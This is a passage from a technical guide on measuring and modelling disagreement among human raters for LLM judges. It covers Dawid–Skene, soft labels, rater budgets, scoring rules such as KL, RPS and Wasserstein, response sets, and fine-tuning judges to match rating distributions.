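Smoothing treats all raters alike. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) instead estimates each rater's pattern of errors, assuming that every item has one true answer. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes how the algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the raters' error patterns. It commonly starts with the majority vote on each item. It then builds a table for each rater, showing how often that person gives each answer when the estimated answer is A, when it is B, and so on. It uses these tables to reweight the votes and update the estimated answers, then repeats the process until the results settle.

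Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says A and the others say B. If the raters err independently, the probability of these ratings is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is true and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is true. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is true is therefore 80%, even though most raters chose B.

These tables take a lot of data to estimate. On a five-point scale, the full model needs 20 numbers per rater. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that this model often overfits small datasets. The simplest variant uses one number per rater.

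Dawid–Skene is useful when careless people answer a factual question. It estimates the probability that an answer is true, which is easy to mistake for a soft label, an estimate of how many people would give that answer. If ten raters are each right 80% of the time and vote 6–4, Dawid–Skene gives the majority answer a probability of 94%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also distinguishes recovering a hidden true label from matching a human distribution.

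The model treats a sincere minority as unreliable when its members disagree with the majority for the same reason on many items. Suppose most raters choose the longer reply 90% of the time, while a minority choose the shorter one 90% of the time. The model will settle on the longer reply as the true answer and estimate that the minority are wrong 90% of the time. It will then count their votes as evidence against the replies they chose. If one majority rater and two minority raters each vote as usual, the model assigns a 99.9% probability to the longer reply being better, even though two of the three raters preferred the shorter one.

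Such minorities are likely on tasks where raters' values shape their labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) includes hate speech and emotion detection among these tasks. Control items are a safer way to find careless raters on them, because someone with unusual tastes can still answer an undisputed question correctly.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) used both approaches to evaluate classifiers that detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. One set of soft labels came from a Beta-Binomial model, the two-answer version of Dirichlet smoothing, and the other from Dawid–Skene. The main comparison came out the same way under both. Checking a conclusion under both takes little extra work, and if it held under only one, researchers would need to explain whether the dissenting raters were careless or sincere.

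### What each summary keeps

A histogram keeps the share of every answer. The mean and variance are more compact and easier to estimate from a few raters, but very different histograms can have the same values for both:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary X | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| Summary Y | 12.5% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 12.5% | 3 | 1 |

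Some raters mildly like summary X, others mildly dislike it, and none consider it average. Three-quarters of the raters of summary Y consider it average, while a few love or hate it. A developer might look for the feature of X that divides people but reasonably leave Y alone.

Means and variances also require ordered answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5. An average of "anger" and "joy" is meaningless. A histogram works for both ordered and unordered answers, but the basic formulas for it ignore order. Under a Dirichlet prior that adds the same number of imaginary ratings to each option, for example, a vote for 5 makes a 4 no more plausible than a 1, even though 4 is closer to 5. Kohli suggests that smoothing towards neighbouring ratings may work better on ordered scales, where people disagree partly because they use the scale differently, but hasn't tested this.

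Raters' stated confidence adds information that a histogram of their choices lacks. Suppose ten raters all choose A but say they are only 60% sure. The histogram shows 100% A, while averaging their stated probabilities gives 60% A. Ten fully confident raters who split 6–4 in favor of A would also average 60%. The first group finds the item hard and the second disagrees about it, so it's better to store choices and confidence separately. A forced choice can also hide that a rater finds several answers acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem.

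### How many raters, and whose opinions

With a budget of 10,000 ratings, a developer could ask 100 people about each of 100 items or one person about each of 10,000. The better choice depends on the purpose. If the developer only wants a chatbot's average score over *n* items with *m* independent raters each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{nm}$$

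where *V*<sub>items</sub> is how much the items' true averages vary, and *V*<sub>raters</sub> is how much raters vary on a typical item. The budget fixes *nm*, so only the first term depends on how the developer divides the ratings, and it is smallest with one rater per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this in practice. Studies with one rating per item gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings on half as many items.

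More raters per item are worthwhile when the spread of ratings matters. Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, one that answered like the human population and one that deviated from it, and measured how many ratings it took to tell them apart reliably. For each dataset, at least one performance measure did this with no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten raters per item. Measures that compare whole distributions benefited most from additional raters. However, the simulated models gave as many answers per item as the humans did, so some of the benefit may have come from measuring the models more precisely.

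The best number of raters per item can be even higher when the same people rate many items, because their personal habits recur instead of averaging out. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), it rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset once the simulation included this effect.

Training seems to need fewer raters. Kohli kept the ChaosNLI items fixed and varied the number of raters. Three raters per item gave 81% of the reduction in KL divergence that 100 raters gave over majority labels, and ten gave 91%. This measure depends mostly on the most popular answer's share, which a small panel estimates fairly well. Learning which items divide people took more raters. Three gave 51% of the possible improvement in entropy correlation, and twenty gave 89%. Singh and colleagues also found that soft labels from an average of 6.7 raters per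 item improved on majority labels in a politeness task. Neither experiment shows whether the same money would have been better spent on new items.

The standard error also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population whose opinion matters. Suppose 20% of younger people and 60% of older people find a joke offensive. A pool that is 80% young will give an estimate of 28%, however large it is, but the figure for a population with equal numbers of both is 40%. A developer who knows the raters' ages can reweight the answers, but this only works if the older raters in the pool resemble older people outside it.

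The number of different raters also matters. Hakimi and colleagues had human labels for 5,000 comments, but the labels came from six crowd workers, so they reflect the views of only six people. Storing an anonymous identifier with every rating at least shows how many people contributed, and makes it possible to predict each rater's answers later.

### Simulated raters

A developer who can't afford a large panel of raters can simulate one by prompting a language model with many personas, such as a retired teacher or a young engineer, and counting the ratings it gives as each. Hakimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which personas affected models' hate-speech labels. The method requires such an effect, but the effect alone doesn't show that the labels change as real people's would. Personas also have to produce the right amount of disagreement within a group, since two retired teachers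 may well rate the same reply differently.

There are some reasons to be cautious about simulating raters without personas. Muscato and colleagues asked three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to label the stance of news articles on controversial topics "according to your perspective". All three agreed on just 11% of the articles, but much of the disagreement seems to reflect the models' own labelling tendencies, as one labelled 69% of the articles "pro" and another only 37%. When Muscato and colleagues trained four classifiers on these labels, three had scores matching those of a classifier that gives every article the same answer. Classifiers trained on human labels were much better at telling the four stances apart.

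The wording of the prompt can also change a simulated panel's opinion. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of comments hostile when asked separately whether each comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, and 30.2% when asked a single overall question. Classifiers trained on the two-question labels were better than those trained on human labels, and the labels cost about a tenth as much. This is strong evidence that a model can supply useful verdicts, but one label per comment gives little information about how people would split.

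Adding more personas doesn't correct an error that they all inherit from the same model. With 1,000 simulated raters, the standard error in the 60/40 example would fall to 1.5 points, but if the model leans ten points too far towards long replies, the result will too. To measure that error, a developer needs real ratings on at least a random sample of items.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this kind of correction on probabilities that three recent models stated directly, without personas. They used these probabilities to estimate how human labels varied between groups of texts, such as news from left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models' probabilities gave better estimates than their single most likely answers in only five of nine comparisons without human labels, but in all nine after correction with a few hundred human judgments.

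## How is a judge scored when there is no single right answer?

Developers usually report a judge's accuracy, the share of items on which its top answer matches the majority of raters. Because accuracy depends only on the top answer, it can't show whether the judge predicts any disagreement, such as the 60/40 split among raters on the earlier pair.

Developers can instead score the judge against one randomly chosen rater per item, but then even the best judge falls short of 100%. Suppose 95%, 80%, 60% and 55% of a population prefer reply A in four pairs. A verdict can match at most the share of raters who hold the most popular view, so the ceiling is the average of those shares:

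$$\frac{95\% + 80\% + 60\% + 55\%}{4} = 72.5\%$$

A judge score of 70% on these pairs is close to the best possible, though it would be poor on a test where all raters agreed. Two randomly chosen raters would agree on these pairs only 65% of the time on average.

Small panels also reduce the highest accuracy a judge can be expected to reach against the majority label. With three raters per pair, the majority would favour A in about 99%, 90%, 65% and 57% of panels for the four example pairs. A judge that always chose the population's favourite would match only 78% of these majority labels on average.

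### Scoring the whole distribution

Other scores use all of the judge's probabilities. Suppose a population of raters would score a summary as follows, and four judges predict the ratings:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Certain judge | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 99% | 0.25% |
| Softened judge | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Generous judge | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
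| Harsh judge | 40% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The softened judge is the certain judge with its logits divided by about 3.3, which flattens the probabilities. The generous judge moves 30% of the probability from 4 to 5, and the harsh judge moves the same amount from 4 to 1.

Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of raters who choose rating *k* and *q<sub>k</sub>* the judge's probability for it. Two of the scores compare these distributions answer by answer:

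$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

$$\text{Jensen–Shannon distance} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}, \quad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The Brier score and the ranked probability score compare the prediction with one rater's answer *y* at a time, then average over the raters:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_y p_y \sum_k \left(q_k - \mathbb{1}[y = k]\right)^2$$

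$$\text{RPS} = \sum_y p_y \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left(Q_k - \mathbb{1}[y \le k]\right)^2$$

Here 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and *Q<sub>k</sub>* is the judge's total probability for ratings up to *k*. With *P<sub>k</sub>* as the matching total for the raters, the Wasserstein distance is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |Q_k - P_k|$$

Lower is better for all five scores:

| Judge | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Brier | RPS | Wasserstein |
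|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Softened | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Generous | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Harsh | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Certain | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

A judge gets a better KL divergence score when it leaves some probability on every answer that people give. The penalty for ruling one out is so heavy that softening the certain judge's prediction cuts its KL by 97%. But KL can fall sharply even when the judge can't tell which summaries people disagree about. Suppose everyone gives a second summary a 4, and each judge makes the same prediction for it as for the first. Softening still cuts the average KL over the two summaries from 0.83 to 0.28, even though the softened judge predicts the same distribution for both.

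The Jensen–Shannon distance can't exceed about 0.83 when computed with natural logarithms, so a few near-zero probabilities can't dominate an average. But it gives almost the same score to a judge that assigns a popular answer 1% probability and one that assigns it 0.01%, which matters if someone later relies on those probabilities.

The Brier score and RPS are proper scoring rules, so a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true shares. Even the perfect judge scores 0.68 and 0.58 here. These floors differ from one set of items to another, so a Brier score of 0.70 could be excellent or poor, and only comparisons on the same items mean much. (With two answers, this version of the Brier score is double the version that counts only the probability of A.)

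Only RPS and the Wasserstein distance account for the order of the ratings. They penalize the harsh judge more than the generous one because a 1 is further from a 4 than a 5 is. This is why Lyu and colleagues use RPS for ordered ratings. The Wasserstein distance is easier to interpret because its unit is rating points. Moving 30% of the probability by one point gives a distance of 0.3, and moving it by three points gives 0.9.

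*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict disagreement. The organizers used to score entries by cross-entropy, which equals KL plus a constant set by the raters, but dropped cross-entropy after earlier research found that it behaved counterintuitively. They now use the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and the Manhattan distance for unordered answers. The Manhattan distance adds up |*p<sub>k</sub>* − *q<sub>k</sub>*| and runs from 0 to 2.

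However, both distances can give overconfident judges better scores when panels are small. If a single rater scores the summary, the certain judge's expected Wasserstein distance from that rating is 0.81, while the perfect judge's is 1.16. With the Manhattan distance, if 90% of people prefer A, a panel of five is unanimous 59% of the time, so a judge gets the lowest expected distance by claiming 100%. The Jensen–Shannon distance also gives the certain judge a better score when there is one rater per item. KL, the Brier score and RPS avoid this problem because their expected values are lowest when the judge predicts the true distribution, whatever the size of the panel.

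### Calibration and entropy

A judge is calibrated if answers it gives a 70% probability turn out to match the label 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. Researchers group the predictions into bins by the probability of the top answer, then compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b|$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* predictions fall in bin *b*, conf<sub>*b*</sub> is the bin's average top probability and acc<sub>*b*</sub> is the share of top answers that match the label.

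A judge's ECE depends heavily on the label it is scored against. The majority gives a 4 to both the divisive summary and the unanimous one, so the certain judge is right both times with 99% confidence, and its ECE is 0.01, which is almost perfect. It is right only 75% of the time when scored against individual raters, and its ECE rises to 0.24. Lail (2026) notes in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that calibration to majority labels is ill-posed when people really disagree. Scoring against individual ratings fixes that problem but leaves another. A judge that assigns a 75% probability to a 4 on both summaries has an ECE of 0, even though the true shares are 50% and 100%, because its two errors cancel.

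To test whether a judge can identify divisive items, researchers often use entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy correlation is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the raters' shares and the entropy of the judge's probabilities. The raters' entropy is 1.36 for the divisive summary and 0 for the unanimous one. When there are two possible answers, softening the judge's probabilities by dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which items have higher entropy, so it can't improve a rank correlation. Label smoothing didn't improve the entropy correlation in Kohli's experiments either, though it lowered KL.

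Entropy ignores which answers people chose. The generous and harsh judges have identical entropies, and a half-and-half split between 3 and 4 has the same entropy as one between 1 and 5. On an ordered scale, the variance at least distinguishes those two splits. A judge's entropies can also correlate perfectly with the human raters' entropies while all being far too low, so the correlation needs to be reported alongside a score such as RPS.

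### What to compare the scores with

A judge should at least beat a forecast made without reading the item. The simplest such forecast predicts the average rating distribution for every item. For the divisive and unanimous summaries, that average is 5%, 5%, 10%, 75% and 5%, and its mean KL is 0.22. The softened judge's was 0.28, so it does worse than this baseline despite its large improvement over the certain judge. Leonardelli and colleagues' competition used a related baseline, the most common distribution in the training data. The average is harder to beat on KL because it has the lowest mean KL of all predictions that ignore the item, when measured on the data it was computed from.

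Comparing one panel of people with another shows how much of the remaining error comes from sampling. Lail split the 100 labels for each ChaosNLI item into halves, and the two halves' distributions differed by an average Manhattan distance of 0.158. The error was about three times as large for GPT-5.6 Terra, an un-tuned judge that predicted the distributions directly. A judge can in principle do better than a second panel, since its predictions needn't contain sampling error. If both halves contribute equally to the 0.158, a judge that predicted the population's true shares exactly would still miss by roughly 0.11.

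Fine-tuning on ratings can teach a judge to distinguish divisive items, or it can merely correct an overconfident or lopsided use of the scale. Post-hoc calibration provides the second benefit without changing the judge's weights, so a calibrated, un-tuned judge is the fairest baseline for a fine-tuned one. On 14 benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues measured a mean Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.565 for an uncalibrated 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.338 after fine-tuning, a 40% reduction. For the un-tuned judge, softening its predictions alone lowered the distance to 0.476, and a more flexible calibration function lowered it to 0.377. The fine-tuned judge's distance was only 10% below that last figure.

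### Separating items by how much people agree

An average over all items can also make a judge look as reliable as a person. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had Claude 3 Sonnet label sentence pairs 20 times each and took its most common answer. They compared Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the human majority with alpha among the five human raters. These are their results for one part of the MNLI collection:

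| Items | Share of items | Alpha among raters | Alpha, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge does worse than a person on items that people find clear but makes up the difference on items that divide them, so it looks as good as a person in the overall figures. Elangovan and colleagues show how little skill this can take by simulating a labeller that answers at random. When two raters disagree on an item, their agreement is zero, so a random answer can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other. The random labeller therefore looks reasonably good on data full of disagreement, and its weakness shows only as the share of clear items grows.

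The gap of 0.17 on these items is an upper estimate of how far the judge falls short of a person. Selecting the unanimous items guarantees that the five raters have an alpha of 1.00, but a sixth person would surely dissent now and then. Holding out one rater before sorting the items, and comparing the judge with that rater, would give a better estimate.

The same experiment shows why the spread of a judge's answers should be tested separately from its accuracy. Even with settings chosen to encourage variation, the judge was almost as consistent on items where three or fewer raters agreed (alpha of 0.93 among its own 20 answers) as on unanimous items (0.97).

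Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement. For matters of perception, such as a text's readability, they also propose a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so that variation among raters doesn't count as error.

### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

These scores all treat a rater's single answer as that person's whole opinion. Guerdan and colleagues object that a rater may find several answers reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. Suppose half the raters consider one comment clearly toxic and the other half consider it clearly harmless. On another comment, every rater finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. If each rater must give one answer, known as forced choice, both comments get a split of about 50/50.

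Each rater can instead mark every answer they find acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues call these answers a response set. With response sets, 50% of raters accept "toxic" for the first comment and 100% accept it for the second. A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic would keep the first and remove the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't recover the response sets unless the task specifies how to respond when several answers fit, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

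Forced choice can therefore favour the wrong judge. Suppose a judge and the raters agree that 100 comments could go either way, but the raters choose "harmless" when in doubt and the judge chooses "toxic". They disagree on all 100 comments under forced choice and on none under response sets. Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the share of raters who accept each answer with the share of the judge's repeated responses that accept it:

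$$\text{MSE} = \text{average over items of } \sum_k \left(\omega_k^{\text{judge}} - \omega_k^{\text{raters}}\right)^2$$

These shares, written *ω<sub>k</sub>*, can add up to more than 100%.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each judge answered every item ten times under forced choice and ten times with response sets. The existing human labels were all forced choices, so they simulated the human response sets by assuming a probability, *β*, that a rater who chose the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis for a range of *β* values.

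Guerdan and colleagues then chose the best judge by each agreement metric and checked how well it did two practical tasks, deciding which texts to filter out and estimating how many texts had a property such as toxicity. In the final version of the study, which used nine commercial models, they found that the usual forced-choice methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

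In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under forced choice, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. Mistral Small was actually the best of the eight, but forced choice ranked it seventh. This happened because the judges resolved doubtful cases differently. On the fluency of summaries, the judges' own values of *β* ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

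When only forced choices were available, the best metric for selecting a judge was KL divergence from the raters to the judge, the direction defined above. It came close to the response-set method until *β* reached about 0.2 to 0.3. This may be because it penalizes a judge for ruling out answers that some people accept. Selecting judges by a single-answer metric, such as accuracy, gave worse results even when *β* was small. KL in the opposite direction also did worse. In one test on fluency, using it led to the selection of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose error in estimating the share of fluent texts was 28 percentage points larger than the best judge's.

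Because nobody collected the human response sets, these results show how badly forced choice can mislead, but not how often it does. The simulation also used one value of *β* for all the items in a task, although raters must find some items more doubtful than others. Even so, adding a "maybe" or "tie" option is an easy remedy that takes almost no extra work. Where developers already have forced-choice data, collecting both forced choices and response sets on just 100 items worked nearly as well in the simulation as having response sets for every item. Marking every acceptable answer takes raters more effort, so it makes sense to start with a small sample.

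### Disagreement and ignorance

A judge that gives two replies 50% each may be predicting that people will split evenly, or may be unable to predict what they will choose. Expert ratings can improve the prediction in the second case, but they won't remove a real disagreement. A developer who can afford expert ratings for only some items, and picks the ones with the highest entropy, will therefore waste money on items where the judge already predicts the split correctly.

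Lail separates the two with a Dirichlet prior centred on the judge's prediction. A small regression, fitted on existing labels, estimates how many real labels the prediction is worth, and any labels already collected for the item count in addition. The entropy of the combined estimate then divides exactly into two parts:

$$\text{total uncertainty} = \text{expected disagreement} + \text{ignorance}$$

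Expected disagreement is the average entropy of the distributions that remain plausible. Ignorance is the average amount one more label would reveal about the true distribution.

Suppose a judge's prediction counts as much as five labels. The judge predicts a 50/50 split on one pair of replies, and ten raters have split 5–5. It predicts 80/20 on another pair, which nobody has rated yet. The evenly split pair has higher total uncertainty (entropy), 0.69 against 0.50, but lower ignorance, 0.03 against 0.08. Choosing pairs by entropy would therefore wrongly send the experts the evenly split pair instead of the unrated one.

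Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to precise. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the dice's true unpredictability. The judge's stated confidence was useless as a measure of ignorance, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when it was precise and the predictions were almost exactly right.

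The test on real disagreement used ChaosNLI. Each item started with between zero and ten labels, and each method chose 10% of the items to send to raters. For the same number of labels, choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error (Manhattan distance summed over the chosen items), 83% more than the 8.2 units removed by choosing by total uncertainty. The advantage grew with larger budgets and disappeared with smaller ones.

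But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full method's result. The judge's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every item in the regression, so ignorance depended almost entirely on how many labels an item already had. The full method could do better where a judge is much more accurate on some subjects than others, as it did in Lail's simulations, but Lail found no public dataset with enough labels to test this. Until someone collects one, a developer whose items have uneven numbers of labels can skip the regression and start with the items that have the fewest.

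## How is a judge trained to match a distribution?

A judge can express a distribution through the probabilities it already assigns to the permitted answers, or by writing a probability, such as "0.6", in its reply. Developers can train either kind of output to match the raters, but the two require different losses and different data.

### Training the token probabilities

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the token probabilities in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper also released as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*. They ask the judge for a one-word verdict with no explanation, read the logits at that position and convert them into probabilities *q*. Fine-tuning then brings *q* closer to the soft label *p*. For one item, the loss is

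$$L = \alpha\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\ln q_r)$$

where *r* is the majority answer and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. An *α* of about 0.8 worked best.

Like cross-entropy with the soft label, the KL term pushes each answer's logit by *p<sub>k</sub>* − *q<sub>k</sub>*, the gap between the raters' share and the judge's probability. The second term is ordinary training on the majority label, which Chen and colleagues add for stability. Together they amount to training on a blended label. With *α* at 0.8, a 60/40 split becomes 68/32, so the second term pushes the judge slightly towards overconfidence.

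The soft label may be wrong, since it often comes from only a few raters. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it at every training step with a nearby distribution *p*′, chosen to have the highest KL divergence from the judge's current prediction. The Euclidean distance between *p*′ and the label is at most 0.25, which allows a shift of up to 18 percentage points when there are two answers. They search for *p*′ in five small steps, each of which moves some probability towards answers that the judge underrates.

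Suppose raters split 60/40 and the judge gives A a probability of 90%. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to each share is ln(*p<sub>k</sub>*/*q<sub>k</sub>*) + 1, or 0.59 for A and 2.39 for B. Multiplying by the step size of 0.05, adding the results to the shares and subtracting the same amount from both so that they sum to 1 gives 55.5/44.5. By the fourth step, the search reaches its limit at 42/58. The next table shows how each version of the label would change the judge if a training step moved the logits by exactly the amount of the push:

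| Training label | Label for A | Push on A's logit | A's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label alone | 60% | −0.30 | 83% |
| Blended with the majority label | 68% | −0.22 | 85% |
| Blended after the worst-case shift | 54% | −0.36 | 81% |

The shifted soft label favours B, although most raters chose A. The harm is limited because the shift reverses direction once the judge becomes less confident than the raters. If the search always found the true worst case, the loss for a single pair would be lowest when the judge gave A a probability of about 60% for a 60/40 split, and 93% for a unanimous vote for A. The worst-case shift would then cancel the tilt towards the majority and also soften unanimous votes, much as label smoothing does. However, a gradient search that starts from an exactly unanimous label can miss the worst case, so the effect in practice depends on the implementation.

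### What the training achieved

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, on four datasets. Besides SummEval and the two inference collections, they used MT-Bench, in which raters compare replies from six chatbots to 80 conversational questions and may declare a tie. Each cell gives the KL divergence, then the accuracy against the majority label:

| Dataset | Qwen, un-tuned | Qwen, majority labels | Qwen, distributions | GPT-4o, un-tuned |
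|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08, 83.1% | 0.72, 92.6% | 0.31, 93.0% | 1.75, 85.5% |
| MNLI | 1.77, 83.5% | 0.74, 89.2% | 0.23, 89.0% | 1.16, 84.2% |
| SummEval | 4.94, 22.7% | 0.74, 45.8% | 0.52, 46.6% | 2.82, 35.2% |
| MT-Bench | 3.36, 62.0% | 0.83, 63.0% | 0.68, 63.6% | 2.48, 68.5% |

Distribution training gave the lowest KL on every dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy. But ordinary training on majority labels achieved 95% of the total KL reduction on SummEval and 94% on MT-Bench. Before tuning, both judges had a higher KL on all four datasets than is possible for a forecast that gives every answer an equal share. The maximum for such a forecast is 1.61 on SummEval's five-point scale and 1.10 on the other datasets, which have three answers.

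Chen and colleagues used only the five most likely tokens, the most that OpenAI's API would return. When people chose a rating outside those five, the size of the KL presumably also depends partly on the tiny probability that the code substitutes for the missing one.

Chen and colleagues didn't include a calibrated un-tuned judge, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing overconfidence. Lyu and colleagues later made that comparison using their own reimplementation of the method. Their fine-tuned judge had a Jensen–Shannon distance 10% below that of the best calibrated judge.

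Picking the majority answer and matching the raters' distribution need separate scores, because a judge can be better at one and worse at the other. On MT-Bench, un-tuned GPT-4o picked the majority answer 5 points more often than the distribution-trained Qwen did, but its KL divergence from the raters' distribution was more than three times as high.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which mattered. On SummEval, the KL rose from 0.52 to 0.54 without the majority term, to 0.64 without the worst-case shift and to 0.75 without the KL term. On MT-Bench, adding the soft-label KL term to majority training lowered the KL only from 0.833 to 0.831, but adding the worst-case shift as well lowered it to 0.675.

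The number of raters probably explains this. MT-Bench guarantees only one rater per comparison. With a single rater, the soft label and the majority label are identical and contain no disagreement for the judge to learn, so the improvement on MT-Bench looks more like a correction for overconfidence.

The SummEval results have a different weakness. Chen and colleagues combined the ratings of three experts and five crowd workers, so most of each soft label came from the crowd workers, whose averages are nearly unrelated to the experts'. Lyu and colleagues found that the five crowd ratings were identical copies in 807 of the 1,600 records, and used only the expert ratings in their own work. A judge trained on the combined ratings may be learning an artefact of data collection or storage.

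Chen and colleagues also tried six values of *α* and six sizes of shift but split the data only into training and test sets, so the reported scores may slightly overstate how well the chosen settings perform.

### How much soft labels add by themselves

The cleanest test of soft labels keeps everything else the same. Singh and colleagues came close, using small classifiers instead of full judges. They converted each text or photograph into a list of numbers with a frozen, pretrained model, then trained one two-layer network on soft labels and another on majority labels. They tuned the training settings separately for each version, then repeated the training with the best settings using ten random seeds.

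| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (inference) | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, harder photographs | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

The three reductions in KL, of 13%, 16% and 32%, are all statistically significant, as is the gain in accuracy on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average reduction, but that is the figure for the photographs alone, and the average is about 20%. Soft labels also helped the classifiers recognize divisive items. The entropy correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs, and by 24% on the politeness data.

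They used KL from the raters to the classifier, as Chen and colleagues did. Reversing the direction weights each error by the model's probability instead of the raters' share, so a model is penalized little for ruling out an answer that people chose. Singh and colleagues mistakenly state that, for a 60/30/10 split, the reversed KL is lowest when the model assigns 100% probability to the first answer. That prediction scores 0.51, while matching the split exactly scores 0. The direction matters only when a model can't match the raters exactly, which is nearly always the case in practice.

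Kohli trained an 86-million-parameter model on ChaosNLI's majority labels, then softened its predictions with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number. Chen and colleagues lacked this control. The scaling lowered the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.212, about a sixth of the reduction that soft labels achieved. The conclusions held when Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the 100 raters and tested against the other 20.

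The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of labels. Kohli updated all the weights of a model that had already been trained on three other inference datasets. Even with majority labels, it reached an entropy correlation of 0.49 on ChaosNLI, compared with 0.28 for Singh and colleagues' classifier trained on soft labels. The two studies used different test items, but the gap is large.

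Softening also can't correct a judge that prefers the answer fewer people chose. If 60% of people choose A and the judge gives A 30%, dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 moves the prediction towards 50% but never past it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) makes this point about opinion questions with several possible answers. Even a separate temperature for every question can't change which answers the judge ranks higher, whereas fine-tuning with cross-entropy on the full distribution can.

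### Training on individual votes

A developer can train on one randomly drawn vote per item instead of the whole soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh proved that both methods have the same expected target, and drawing votes works with standard training code. In their test on CIFAR-10H photographs with all of the roughly 50 votes per item, drawing a new vote each epoch gave a loss of 0.505 and soft labels gave 0.510, which isn't a significant difference.

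When each photograph had only a few votes, training on individual votes worked better than training on soft labels. With five votes per photograph, the loss was 0.560 for individual votes and 0.586 for soft labels. With ten, it was 0.549 and 0.579. Going through each photograph's votes in turn, one per epoch, lowered the 0.549 to 0.537. The gains were larger on photographs whose few votes did not reflect the full panel's votes well. One likely reason is that a network can memorize an inaccurate soft label exactly, but a label that keeps changing is harder to memorize.

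Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their judges for only two epochs, which would give each item two draws, so it isn't clear that the advantage seen in image classifiers would carry over to judges.

### Losses for ordered scales

Cross-entropy and KL ignore the order of the rating scale. The ranked probability score (RPS) accounts for it and, because it is a proper scoring rule, also works as a training loss. Averaged over an item's ratings, RPS equals the squared distance between the judge's cumulative probabilities and the raters' cumulative shares, plus a constant.

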